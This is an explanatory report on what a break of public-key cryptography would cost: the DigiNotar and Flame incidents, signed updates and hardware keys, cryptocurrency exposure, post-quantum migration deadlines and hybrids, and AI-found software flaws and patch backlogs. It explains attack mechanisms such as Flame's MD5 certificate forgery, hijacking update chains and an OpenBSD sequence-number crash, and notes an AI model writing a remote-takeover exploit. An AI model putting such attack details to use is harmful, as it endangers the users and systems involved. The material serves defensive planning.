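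That decision also affected the owners of genuine certificates. DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, and the government used some of them for services such as online identity. CIO reports that the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, warned that withdrawing them all at once could block automated traffic between computers. The vehicle registration authority, for example, had to switch at the same time as every organisation connected to it, including the police and insurers. Dutch agencies therefore kept using certificates they no longer trusted for a while, because stopping would have done more damage. Microsoft delayed its protective update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, as Forstrom explained in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (2011).

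The Netherlands recovered fairly easily because other authorities could issue trustworthy certificates. Payments, railways and Schiphol airport were unaffected. ENISA doubted that browser makers could have dropped a much larger authority, such as Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market. A general break of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures would make certificates from every authority that relies on them untrustworthy at the same time, as DigiNotar's were.

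### Flame and the signed-update problem

Some of the false DigiNotar certificates were for Microsoft's update addresses. Microsoft said attackers could not use them to install anything, because Windows also checks for Microsoft's signature on the update itself. Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran, got past that check.

In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed how Flame's makers forged a Microsoft certificate. The attackers exploited MD5, an old hash function first broken in practice in 2004. Since a signature covers only a file's fingerprint, they prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. A Microsoft licensing service signed the one that looked harmless, and the signature was equally valid on the other, which let its holder sign software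 as Microsoft. An infected computer could then pose as the update server for others on its local network and offer them Flame as a security patch.

Fillinger and Stevens estimated that each attempt to match the fingerprints took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores. A university could have afforded that. Microsoft had been moving its signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked the licensing service, and this omission endangered every version of Windows. Flame had been active for at least two years before it was discovered.

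Microsoft could cancel the affected certificates because its other signatures were still secure. A break of both RSA and elliptic curves would remove that remedy. Suppose a computer accepts updates signed with its manufacturer's RSA key. The manufacturer writes an update that replaces RSA with ML-DSA, and signs it with RSA because the computer can't yet check anything else. An attacker can sign a malicious update in the same way, and the computer can't tell the two apart. If it installs the attacker's update first, that update can make it accept only the attacker's key from then on, which locks the manufacturer out.

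The manufacturer therefore needs to deliver the replacement before attackers have the method, while RSA signatures can still be trusted. This is a strong argument against publishing at once and for telling operating system makers early. Once attackers have the method, only slower routes remain. A technician can carry the update to each machine, or the manufacturer can print the update's fingerprint in newspapers for owners to compare, since hash functions would still work. These routes could work for a data centre but not for most phone owners.

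### Keys fixed in hardware

Some devices can't accept a new algorithm even from a technician with a genuine update. The factory writes a public key, or the fingerprint of one, into a phone's permanent memory, and the main chip uses it to check the first program it runs when the phone starts. That program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks later updates. Engineers call the starting point a root of trust. They make it permanent so that an attacker who controls everything else on the device can't change it, but this means the manufacturer can't change it either.

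If the signature algorithm fails, a forger can replace the first program a device runs, which starts before any security software can detect the change. A lasting repair may require a new chip. In its advisory of 2 December, the NSA identified firmware signatures (firmware is the software built into a device) and hardware roots of trust as hard to update, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The agency warned that devices without quantum-resistant protection might need costly replacement. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency also wanted operators to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

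The NSA approves two signature schemes for firmware, LMS and XMSS (listed in Stern, 2026). Both depend only on hash functions, so they would remain secure even if RSA and ML-DSA were broken. They protect only devices whose makers built in support for them.

### Logins, payments, passports and messages

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the Google paper whose quantum circuit was kept secret, lists many other systems that rely on elliptic curves.

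Secure Shell (SSH), which administrators use to control servers remotely, would fail. A server can store an administrator's public key and admit anyone who signs with the matching private key. An attacker who could compute the private key from the public one could log in without stealing a password. If the administrator runs a cloud service, the attacker might reach thousands of customers' data.

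Banks use encryption to protect customers' connections and the payments banks send each other. A forger might pose as a bank and order transfers, but Babbush and colleagues point out that traditional finance has several safeguards against fraud. Banks can also delay or reverse a suspicious payment. The greater danger may be that banks stop sending payments to each other because they can't tell which instructions are genuine.

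An electronic passport contains a chip with the holder's details, digitally signed by the government that issued it. A forger who could fake that signature could make a chip with any name and photograph that would pass the electronic check. Border officers would have to rely on the printed booklet and government databases until travellers had new passports, unless the chips already supported a second algorithm, as Estonia's identity cards did in 2017.

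Private messaging apps set up encryption keys between users' phones, so the company carrying the messages can't read them. After a break, the company and anyone else who had recorded the traffic could read the messages they had stored. An attacker could also pose as one of a user's contacts.

### Cryptocurrencies

A bitcoin belongs to whoever can sign with the right private key. Most Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the public key, and the owner reveals the key when she spends. But the oldest type of address shows the public key from the start, and owners who reuse an address after spending from it also leave their public keys exposed. If public-key cryptography broke, a thief could take as long as he liked to work out the private keys from these public keys.

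Babbush and colleagues put the amount behind the oldest type of address at more than 1.7 million bitcoins. Estimates of the total with exposed keys vary:

| Source | Bitcoins with exposed keys |
|---|---|
| Citi Institute's *Quantum Threat* (2026) | 4.5–6.7 million |
| Allianz's *Cracking finance* | About 6 million |
| CryptoSlate's *Why Google's quantum research targeted Bitcoin first and why that matters now* | About 6.9 million |

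Allianz's figure is 30% of all bitcoins, which it valued at $400 billion.

A faster attack would also threaten coins whose public keys are still hidden. Spending bitcoin reveals the owner's public key, and the payment then waits about ten minutes on average before it enters the public ledger. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a suitable quantum computer could find the private key in about nine minutes, so a thief could sometimes redirect the payment in time. A method that ran overnight would almost always be too slow, unless the thief could divide the work among many machines. If the attack was too slow, an owner could keep spending as long as she moved her remaining coins to a new address with each payment.

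Victims would probably not get their money back, since blockchains generally have no one who can reverse a fraudulent payment. If a coin's owner has died or lost the key, no one can move the coin to a safer address. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and vulnerable. Bitcoin's users could agree to disable these coins, but that would also confiscate coins from owners who were just slow to move them.

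Bitcoin's ledger would survive, because the computers that add to it compete by computing hashes, which don't depend on public-key cryptography. Ethereum's ledger relies on signed votes, and an attacker who could forge more than half of them could rewrite its recent history. Citi notes that harvesting encrypted traffic to decrypt later does not let anyone steal blockchain funds retroactively, though it can expose private communications about them.

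Bitcoin holders can also lose money before any theft. The price fell nearly 14% on 3 December 2026, the day after the NSA's warning, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*, although nobody had confirmed a threat to Bitcoin.

### Silent, public or expensive

The damage also depends on who has the method and how many resources it takes to use. If one government had a method that took few resources and kept it secret, it would mostly read messages rather than forge signatures, because forgeries leave evidence. The DigiNotar attack ended after someone posted a false certificate, and Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the Flame attack from a single certificate. Shops, banks and software updates would keep working normally, but the government's targets would lose their privacy without knowing it, including in messages they sent years earlier.

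If a way to break public-key cryptography with little computing power became public, forgery would be the more urgent problem. Organisations would probably protect themselves by switching off remote logins and automatic updates, but without updates, ordinary software flaws would go unrepaired. The Korea Times reports that 73% of human traffic on Cloudflare's network already uses post-quantum encryption. Someone who only recorded those connections couldn't read them. But if the website still proved its identity with RSA or an elliptic curve, an attacker on the route could forge its certificate, make a separate post-quantum connection to each side and read everything sent between them.

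If breaking keys were expensive, secrecy would survive much better than authenticity. If breaking one key cost $1 million, for example, reading a million recorded web connections would cost $1 trillion, because modern connections normally use a fresh key agreement each time. But breaking one certificate authority's key for $1 million would let the attacker impersonate any website to anyone whose browser trusted that authority. A software maker's update key could be worth even more. Attackers who wanted money would start with the richest exposed cryptocurrency accounts. CryptoSlate reports that a quantum computer could empty the 1,000 wealthiest on Ethereum in nine days. Most people's own keys would be safe, but these people would still depend on a few keys worth attacking.

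The gap would narrow if attackers could reuse part of the work. Babbush and colleagues describe a quantum attack in which a machine can do half the computation before it receives the victim's key.

In all three cases, symmetric encryption would still work between people who already shared a key. Two embassies could use keys delivered by courier, and a strong password would still keep the files on an encrypted laptop private. This assumes that the computers are secure, since an attacker who has taken over a laptop through a fake update can copy the password as the owner types it.

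### Estimates of the cost

The most detailed loss estimates are for an attack on a single bank's access to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, modelled such an attack by a quantum computer. It estimated that the attack would cause a six-month recession and reduce annual US output by 10% to 17%, an indirect loss of $2 trillion to $3.3 trillion. Citi Institute gives the same figures and says the attack would cut one of the five largest US banks off from Fedwire for one day.

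Hudson Institute's *Getting the Big Banks to Confront the Quantum Challenge* estimates losses of $730 billion to $1.95 trillion from a similar attack, a range entirely below the other estimate. In its scenario, bank runs and a cash shortage impair nearly 60% of the banking system's assets. Most of the loss therefore comes from panic spreading to other banks, which the Federal Reserve would try to stop by lending to them. The estimates are best read as a bad case for one bank's failure.

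Allianz cites a much lower figure, a loss of more than 1% of GDP over 15 to 20 years, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Allianz also spreads Hudson's $3.3 trillion over six quarters instead of six months.

None of these figures can be used to estimate the cost of a public method that broke RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography everywhere. That cost would depend on how long banks stopped paying each other and how many devices accepted false updates before their makers could fix them. DigiNotar and Flame are of little help in estimating it, because in both cases most of the world's digital signatures could still be trusted. The harm from lost secrecy is even harder to estimate, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much encrypted traffic they have stored.

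## How long it takes to replace broken cryptography

A broken algorithm keeps doing damage as long as people use it. Past replacements have taken 10 to 15 years, according to NIST cryptographer Dustin Moody, cited in The Korea Times. Some old algorithms have stayed in use much longer.

### Five algorithms that outlasted their security

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, and the other three algorithms in this table are symmetric ciphers.

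| Algorithm | First serious attack | Practical attack | Official withdrawal | Last notable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (1977) | 1977, a design for a $20 million key-search machine | 1998 | 2005 | Windows network logins, as an option until 2025 |
| Triple DES (1999) | 1981, on a version with two keys | 2016 | 2024 | Some card-payment systems still use it |
| MD5 (1992) | 1996 | 2004 | 2011, for signatures | RADIUS, a network login protocol that researchers attacked in 2024 |
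| SHA-1 (1995) | 2005 | 2017 | 2013 for new signatures, 2030 for everything else | Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, used it by default in 2025 |
| RC4 (1987) | 2001 | 2001 on Wi-Fi, 2015 on websites | 2015, for web connections | Windows network logins, where Microsoft began phasing it out in 2026 |

DES failed because its keys have only 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours by trying one after another. NIST adopted Triple DES, which applies DES three times, as a stopgap in 1999. AES followed in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a 23-year transition.

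Replacing SHA-1 will take even longer. It produces a 160-bit fingerprint, so finding two files with the same fingerprint should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. In 2005 researchers found a way to do this in fewer steps. The next year NIST urged US agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, but it now expects to finish removing SHA-1 at the end of 2030.

DES, Triple DES and MD5 were officially withdrawn seven or eight years after a practical attack on each. Browser makers acted sooner on SHA-1. Chrome stopped accepting website certificates signed with it in January 2017, a month before researchers published the first two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. A few companies make nearly all browsers and can update them over the internet, so they could set a deadline and hold website owners to it. Few other digital systems have anyone who can enforce such a deadline.

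### Why replacement takes so long

Two computers need a common algorithm to communicate securely. If a shop switches off an old cipher on its server, it loses every customer whose software supports nothing newer, and it often can't tell in advance how many that will be. Barker and colleagues write that programmers and administrators therefore put off removing algorithms even after they are disallowed. RC4 stayed in browsers until Andrei Popov, a Microsoft engineer, led an effort to stop its use.

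Leaving the old algorithm switched on can also undo the benefit of the new one. When two computers connect, they compare lists of the algorithms they support and choose one. In a downgrade attack, someone on the route tampers with this exchange so that both sides settle for a weak algorithm they would normally avoid. In 2015 researchers showed that many browsers and servers would still accept 512-bit RSA keys, which almost nobody used on purpose any more. The size was left over from US export rules of the 1990s, and an attacker could factor such a key in about seven hours for roughly $100.

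Old devices cause another delay. NIST accepted 1,024-bit RSA keys for signatures in 2000 and raised the minimum to 2,048 bits in 2013. Many devices have a fixed key size, so their owners could comply only by buying new devices. Remote sensors and spacecraft are even harder to replace because they are hard to reach. Certificate authorities have a similar problem with their own certificates, which they often expect to last for decades. If a browser stops accepting the signature algorithm on one of these certificates, it also rejects every website certificate that depends on that certificate.

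Most organisations also don't know all the cryptography they use and lack a budget for replacing it, Benjamin Vigouroux of Orange Business told The Korea Times. Part of the reason they don't know is that applications and devices often come with their own copies of the algorithms, as the security company QuSecure points out in MeriTalk. An administrator who updates a server's shared library may leave a dozen private copies untouched.

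Organizations are also slow to replace weak algorithms because the weakness causes no visible trouble. A connection encrypted with RC4 looks the same to its user as one encrypted with AES. Managers have little reason to pay for a replacement that leaves the system doing what it did before, sometimes more slowly. Some browsers now warn users about disallowed algorithms, which gives website owners a reason to act because their customers can see the problem.

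Even organisations with strong reasons to hurry fall behind in replacing cryptography. When the body that sets policy for US national security systems updated its rules in 2024, it revoked eight years' worth of waivers from the earlier version, according to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024).

### Shor's algorithm and the shrinking quantum computer

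Quantum computers prompted the largest replacement so far. Earlier transitions usually replaced one algorithm at a time, but this one has to replace all the public-key algorithms in common use.

Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm can also compute discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Longer keys offer little protection against such a computer. Doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits makes factoring with the number field sieve hundreds of billions of times slower, but it increases the work required for Shor's algorithm only about eightfold. Symmetric ciphers are much less affected, and for them the NSA calls for AES with 256-bit keys.

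Nobody has built a quantum computer that could do this. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so prone to error that engineers expect to need hundreds or thousands of physical qubits to make one reliable qubit. Researchers' estimates of how many physical qubits an attack would need have fallen quickly.

| Published | By | Key to break | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million |
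| 2025 | Craig Gidney | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million |
| March 2026 | Google | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 |
| March 2026 | Oratomic, a quantum computing company | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 10,000 |

The last two figures are not directly comparable with the first two, since elliptic-curve keys are shorter and can be broken with a smaller machine. Oratomic also assumes a different kind of hardware, which stores each qubit in a single atom and usually runs more slowly. Its paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. According to MindStudio, citing *Time*, Jeff Thompson of Princeton cautioned that many of the paper's assumptions were untested and that it is easy to lower the estimated size of a computer by assuming better qubits.

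Between 2019 and 2025, better algorithms and error correction cut Gidney's estimate of the qubits needed for the break twentyfold, from 20 million to 1 million. In a review of the migration, Cloudflare calculated that if Google doubled its number of qubits every year and a half, it would reach 20 million in 2052 but 1 million in 2045, so the lower estimate would bring the break seven years closer. At the same rate, a requirement of 10,000 qubits would bring it forward another ten years, to about 2035. Cloudflare calls the calculation guesswork, and it is most useful for showing how far the date can move through better methods alone.

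Others expect a break sooner. Google aims to finish its own migration by 2029, and Cloudflare (2026) infers from Google's priorities that Google fears a break as early as 2030. The Korea Times reports that some experts see a significant chance of one between 2029 and 2031. NSA wrote in 2024 that it did not know when a quantum computer capable of such a break would exist, and that experts disagreed widely.

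Public progress may give little warning before quantum computers can break keys in use. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number that a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15. It adds that, even by conservative estimates, quantum computers would break keys in use less than three years after overtaking ordinary computers at factoring. Scott Aaronson predicted at the end of 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates, to avoid helping adversaries. In March 2026, Google and Oratomic withheld important details of their methods.

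### Finding the replacements

NIST asked cryptographers worldwide for quantum-resistant designs in December 2016. It had received 82 by the deadline a year later and accepted 69 as complete. Anyone could then attack them in public, and researchers broke several within weeks. NIST reduced the field to 26 designs in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020.

Researchers were still finding serious breaks very late in NIST's selection process. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a key for Rainbow, one of the three finalist signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop. In July NIST chose Kyber for key establishment and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. Before the end of that month, researchers broke SIKE, which NIST had kept as a possible addition.

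On 13 August 2024 NIST published three post-quantum standards, ML-KEM (from Kyber), ML-DSA (from Dilithium) and SLH-DSA (from SPHINCS+). The first two are based on lattices, while SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) describes SLH-DSA as a robust fallback with larger signatures and slower signing. In March 2025 NIST also picked HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, and expected to finish that standard in 2027.

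The competition worked, because researchers broke Rainbow and SIKE before anyone depended on them. But the first standards took nearly eight years to produce, and most organisations could only start replacing their systems after that.

### The deadlines

The order that President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), covers the most important federal systems outside national security. Vought, who runs the White House budget office, issued detailed instructions two days later. NSA sets the rules for classified and military systems. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes recommended dates, which Biometric Update reports it left unchanged after Anthropic's lattice papers. These were the main targets on 4 December 2026:

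| Date | Set by | What should be finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | NSA | All new purchases for national security systems use the new algorithms |
| 2027 | Cloudflare | All its services |
| 2028 | NCSC | Initial planning |
| 2029 | Google | Its own systems |
| End of 2030 | White House | Key establishment in the most important federal systems |
| End of 2030 | NSA | Removal of equipment that can't run the new algorithms |
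| 2031 | NCSC | High-priority systems |
| End of 2031 | White House | Signatures in the most important federal systems |
| End of 2031 | NSA | Compulsory use of the new algorithms in national security systems |
| 2035 | White House budget office and NCSC | Everything else |

The June order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, as Otto reports, but only for key establishment in the most important systems. Vought gives agencies until 2035 for the rest and lets them take into account what they can buy by then.

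Under his timetable, agencies spend 2026 and 2027 mainly on finding out what cryptography they have and planning what to do about it. In 2027 and 2028 they run pilots and move a few systems early, and they do most of the urgent work between 2028 and 2030. They first have to replace whatever can't support the new algorithms at all.

The order calls for a draft rule by 19 December 2026 that would require many federal contractors to comply with NIST's post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. Most other companies have no legal deadline, though standards bodies will put pressure on them. NIST plans to disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures of every size after 2035, according to *NIST, NCCoE, NSA*, a summary by the research institute FBK. On 3 December NIST promised to bring its schedule forward but gave no new dates.

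Governments set all these dates on the assumption that the threat is a quantum computer that somebody still has to build. The dates reflect how long governments thought they could take, so they are little guide to how fast people could move in an emergency.

### How far the migration has got

Key agreement between browsers and large websites has changed fastest. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and switched on post-quantum encryption for the websites it serves in 2022. Most people who use it did nothing except let their browsers update. Post-quantum encryption protected 29% of human traffic on Cloudflare's network at the start of 2025, according to BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks shaped the internet in 2025*. That share rose to 52% by that December, more than 65% by April 2026 and 73% by December 2026.

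Cloudflare's figure measures only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. The company often has to fetch the page over a second connection, from a server its customer runs, called the origin server. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that only 18% of origin servers support post-quantum cryptography. An eavesdropper could record the traffic on that second connection instead. According to the article, aviation, healthcare and industrial control will probably be slower to switch than consumer software.

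Older servers slow even the switch to post-quantum key agreement. iTnews explains that the usual post-quantum method for web connections works only with version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that browsers use to encrypt traffic. Version 1.3 came out in 2018, and US agencies have until January 2030 to support it.

Signatures are much further behind, mainly because the new ones are large. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A web connection normally involves several signatures, so a direct replacement would add about 15 kilobytes, according to Tom's Hardware. The Domain Name System has even less room, since operators try to keep each answer below about 1,200 bytes. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* describes how its public resolver handles the bigger signatures. NIST is considering nine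 more signature schemes, but Cloudflare recommends using ML-DSA in the meantime.

For websites, Cloudflare plans to introduce Merkle Tree Certificates in 2027, which let a certificate authority sign a whole batch of certificates at once. The authority hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole batch. It signs that hash, which browsers can download in advance. A website then sends only the hashes that link its own certificate to the signed one. In a batch of a million certificates, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Browsers and certificate authorities both have to adopt the new format before it protects anyone.

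Partial adoption helps less with signatures than with key agreement. Once two computers agree on a key with ML-KEM, their connection is safe from someone who can break only elliptic curves. But if a browser accepts both ML-DSA and elliptic-curve certificates, an attacker can forge an elliptic-curve certificate even for a website that has upgraded. Websites are fully protected only when browsers stop accepting elliptic-curve certificates, which they can't do until nearly every website has switched.

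Hardware takes the longest to fix, because many devices can never change the algorithm that checks their firmware. In 2024, the NSA said it wanted manufacturers to start replacing firmware signatures in 2025, before the other cryptography in their products. Standards for post-quantum federal identity cards are still being drafted, and NIST published working drafts in June 2026.

The cost looks manageable for a large organisation that can spread it out. Jean-François Bobier of Boston Consulting Group told The Korea Times that the total would be equivalent to 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spent over several years. That estimate would be of little use in an emergency, when everyone would want the same engineers and new chips at once.

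### Hybrids

Organisations can move to a new algorithm before they fully trust it by using it together with an old one. In a hybrid, an attacker has to break both. Vought sets out how this works in TLS 1.3:

1. The browser sends two public values, one for an elliptic-curve method and one for ML-KEM.
2. The server sends back its own value for each method.
3. Both computers work out two secret numbers, one from each method.
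4. They join the two numbers and feed the result into a function that produces the keys for the session.

Someone who can break only elliptic curves or only ML-KEM learns half of the input to the last step, which is not enough to work out the keys. The elliptic-curve part adds only 64 bytes to the 2,272 that ML-KEM-768 needs. For signatures, the signer produces one of each kind and the recipient checks both.

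In 2024, NSA argued against requiring hybrids. It said that they make programs more complicated, and that security products fail more often because of programming and configuration mistakes than because of broken algorithms. Users would also have to migrate a second time to remove the old algorithm. The agency made an exception for a protocol that sets up private networks, because its opening messages have no room for the key of the largest ML-KEM version. In that protocol, the two computers first agree on a conventional key and use it to protect the larger exchange.

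Many cryptographers disagree. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrids after Anthropic's lattice papers, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group gave similar advice. The NSA itself pointed operators to hybrid key exchange for TLS in its December advisory.

Hybrids now seem the better choice for key agreement on the web. Programmers have already written and tested the code, and AI systems have made a sudden failure of one algorithm easier to imagine. If each algorithm had a 2% chance of failing over ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.04%. The real figure would be higher, because an AI company that found a way to break one might well use the same system on the other. NSA's objection is stronger for firmware signatures, where a small chip has to check both signatures and nobody can correct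 a mistake in the code later.

A hybrid also has to combine algorithms that are likely to withstand the same attacker. If elliptic curves are paired with ML-KEM, only ML-KEM protects against a quantum computer. Barker and colleagues note that some standards bodies are considering hybrids of two post-quantum algorithms instead.

### Cryptographic agility

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system that uses it. Engineers achieve it through fairly ordinary design choices. A program should call a shared library instead of containing its own copy of a cipher. An administrator should be able to change the algorithm in a settings file, without needing a new version of the program. Messages should carry a label that identifies the algorithm, with some labels reserved for future algorithms. Devices need enough memory and processing power for larger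 keys than they use today.

An organisation also has to know what it needs to replace. Vought wants agencies to use automated scanners to compile a cryptographic bill of materials, which lists every algorithm in each product and the algorithm's location. The June order gives US officials until March 2027 to publish guidance on what such a list should contain.

Certificates are already becoming easier to replace. The industry group that sets the rules for web certificates cut their maximum lifetime to 200 days in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 days in March 2029. Website owners will have to automate renewal, and they can change a certificate's algorithm when they renew it. Shorter lifetimes don't help with the certificate authorities' own long-lived certificates, which browser and device makers have to add to their products before websites can rely on them.

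Agility adds risk, because every extra algorithm is more code that could contain a mistake, and an attacker can try to influence which algorithm is chosen. The designers of WireGuard, a program for private networks, deliberately offered no choice of algorithms, so if one fails, every user has to install a new version. This is simpler and safer from day to day, and it works as long as all users can update quickly, but it would be a poor design for devices that are slow to update, such as water meters.

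Agile systems also need a sound algorithm to switch to, and a way to receive the update that doesn't depend on the broken one.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. Some data will be exposed if

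x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 7 years, and the old encryption will be broken in 12. A record sent under the old encryption at the end of year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but an eavesdropper who stored it can read it in year 12, five years too early.

Anything the hospital sends with the old algorithm after year 2 will still be sensitive in year 12, so five years of traffic, from year 2 to year 7, is at risk. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish the migration in two years instead of seven. It could also move its most sensitive traffic first, as Vought tells agencies to do.

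For most signatures x is zero, because a forger can't interfere with a conversation that is already over. The hospital's seven-year migration would then finish with five years to spare. But a key fixed in hardware stays in use as long as the device does. If a manufacturer builds a scanner with an RSA update key in year 7 and the hospital uses it for 15 years, the scanner will accept forged updates from year 12 to year 22.

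The inequality is most useful when people have some idea of z. Nobody has any idea of z for a break that an AI system might find, and it could be zero, so planners can only work with probabilities. If the chance of a break were 5% each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of one arriving during a migration would be about 30% over seven years and 14% over three. Migrating faster lowers the risk, but no migration can be certain of finishing in time.

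### A break without the warning

The post-quantum migration has had favorable conditions. Shor published his algorithm in 1994, and more than 30 years later nobody could run it on a real key. Cryptographers knew which algorithms would fail and roughly what kind of machine would break them, and NIST had time to spend eight years choosing replacements. The official schedules still run to 2035, 41 years after Shor's paper.

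An AI system might find an attack that runs on computers people already own. Barker and colleagues write that algorithms rarely fail without warning, and the history of DES and SHA-1 supports this. But Rainbow and SIKE failed with little warning after years of public review, and a few people working at human speed found those attacks. Old, heavily studied algorithms usually weaken gradually, but that pattern is a less reliable guide to how young algorithms will fail or what a large automated search might find.

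If the attack broke only RSA and elliptic curves, the work done so far would still help, whatever its original purpose. People who had already moved to ML-KEM would keep their new messages private. The others would have to choose between safety and staying connected. Barker and colleagues describe an emergency in which administrators pick a date and switch off the broken algorithm, cutting off everyone who hasn't upgraded. On Cloudflare's December figures, that would affect 27% of human traffic and more than four-fifths of origin servers. Many administrators would keep the broken algorithm running despite the risk of attack.

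The time an emergency replacement takes would depend on the system. A cloud company whose servers support the new algorithms could require them within days, and browser makers could probably distribute an update within weeks. Website certificates would take longer, since no widely trusted post-quantum certificate authorities existed in December 2026. Keys fixed in hardware would stay in use until somebody replaced the machine. Someone who found a break and wanted to withhold the method until most users had switched would have to specify which users they meant. Waiting for browsers might take a few more years, but waiting for everything on the official schedules would mean keeping the method secret until 2035.

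An attack on the lattice-based replacements would do the most harm to the organisations that had migrated most diligently. Anthropic's lattice papers raised this possibility without coming near a practical attack, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group advised users to keep migrating. That advice is sound while the attack remains theoretical. If someone found a practical one, users of ML-KEM alone would be exposed at once, while users of hybrids would still have the protection of elliptic curves. HQC would be the obvious successor for key establishment, but few products support it, and organisations would have to repeat their inventories, pilots and purchases. Until they finished, some might have to re-enable the elliptic curves that NSA had told them to remove.

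## Whether repairs can keep pace with mass discovery of software flaws

If an AI system returned a list of software flaws rather than a way to break an algorithm, programmers could fix every flaw, but they might not have time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. By November, the programmers who maintain open-source software had repaired 629 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found in their projects.

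### What the model found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding security flaws with AI. The researchers put a program and its source code in a computing environment cut off from the internet and asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

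One flaw had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When some data sent over the internet goes missing, the receiving computer tells the sender which ranges of bytes arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each range but not the start. The byte numbers wrap around after about four billion, like a car's odometer. If an attacker gave a start about two billion away from the real data, OpenBSD treated it as both before a gap and after everything received so far. It deleted its only record of a gap, tried to attach a new record to the deleted one, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

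The model could also write attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a working program the next morning.

Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had patched them. They published hashes of some of their reports instead. A hash doesn't reveal the report, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can confirm that Anthropic had it in April by checking that it produces the same hash.

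### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In October it moved the partners into a broader programme that has three levels of access and takes applications from security professionals.

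Much less money went directly to the people who had to make the repairs. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that Anthropic and six other companies and laboratories also funded $12.5 million in grants in March to help maintainers deal with the reports. Together, these sums equal at most about a sixth of the credits, though partners could also use the credits to write repairs.

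### From candidate to repair

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched in the project's own code | 629 |
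| Installed by users | Unknown |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws straight to maintainers without an outside review, so some reported flaws are not among the confirmed ones. The confirmed flaws include duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix, according to the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

The backlog of unpatched flaws has grown since the spring. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a mailing-list message in Openwall's archive (2026). Since then it has reported about 650 a month, and maintainers have patched about 100 a month. The true number of patches may be somewhat higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

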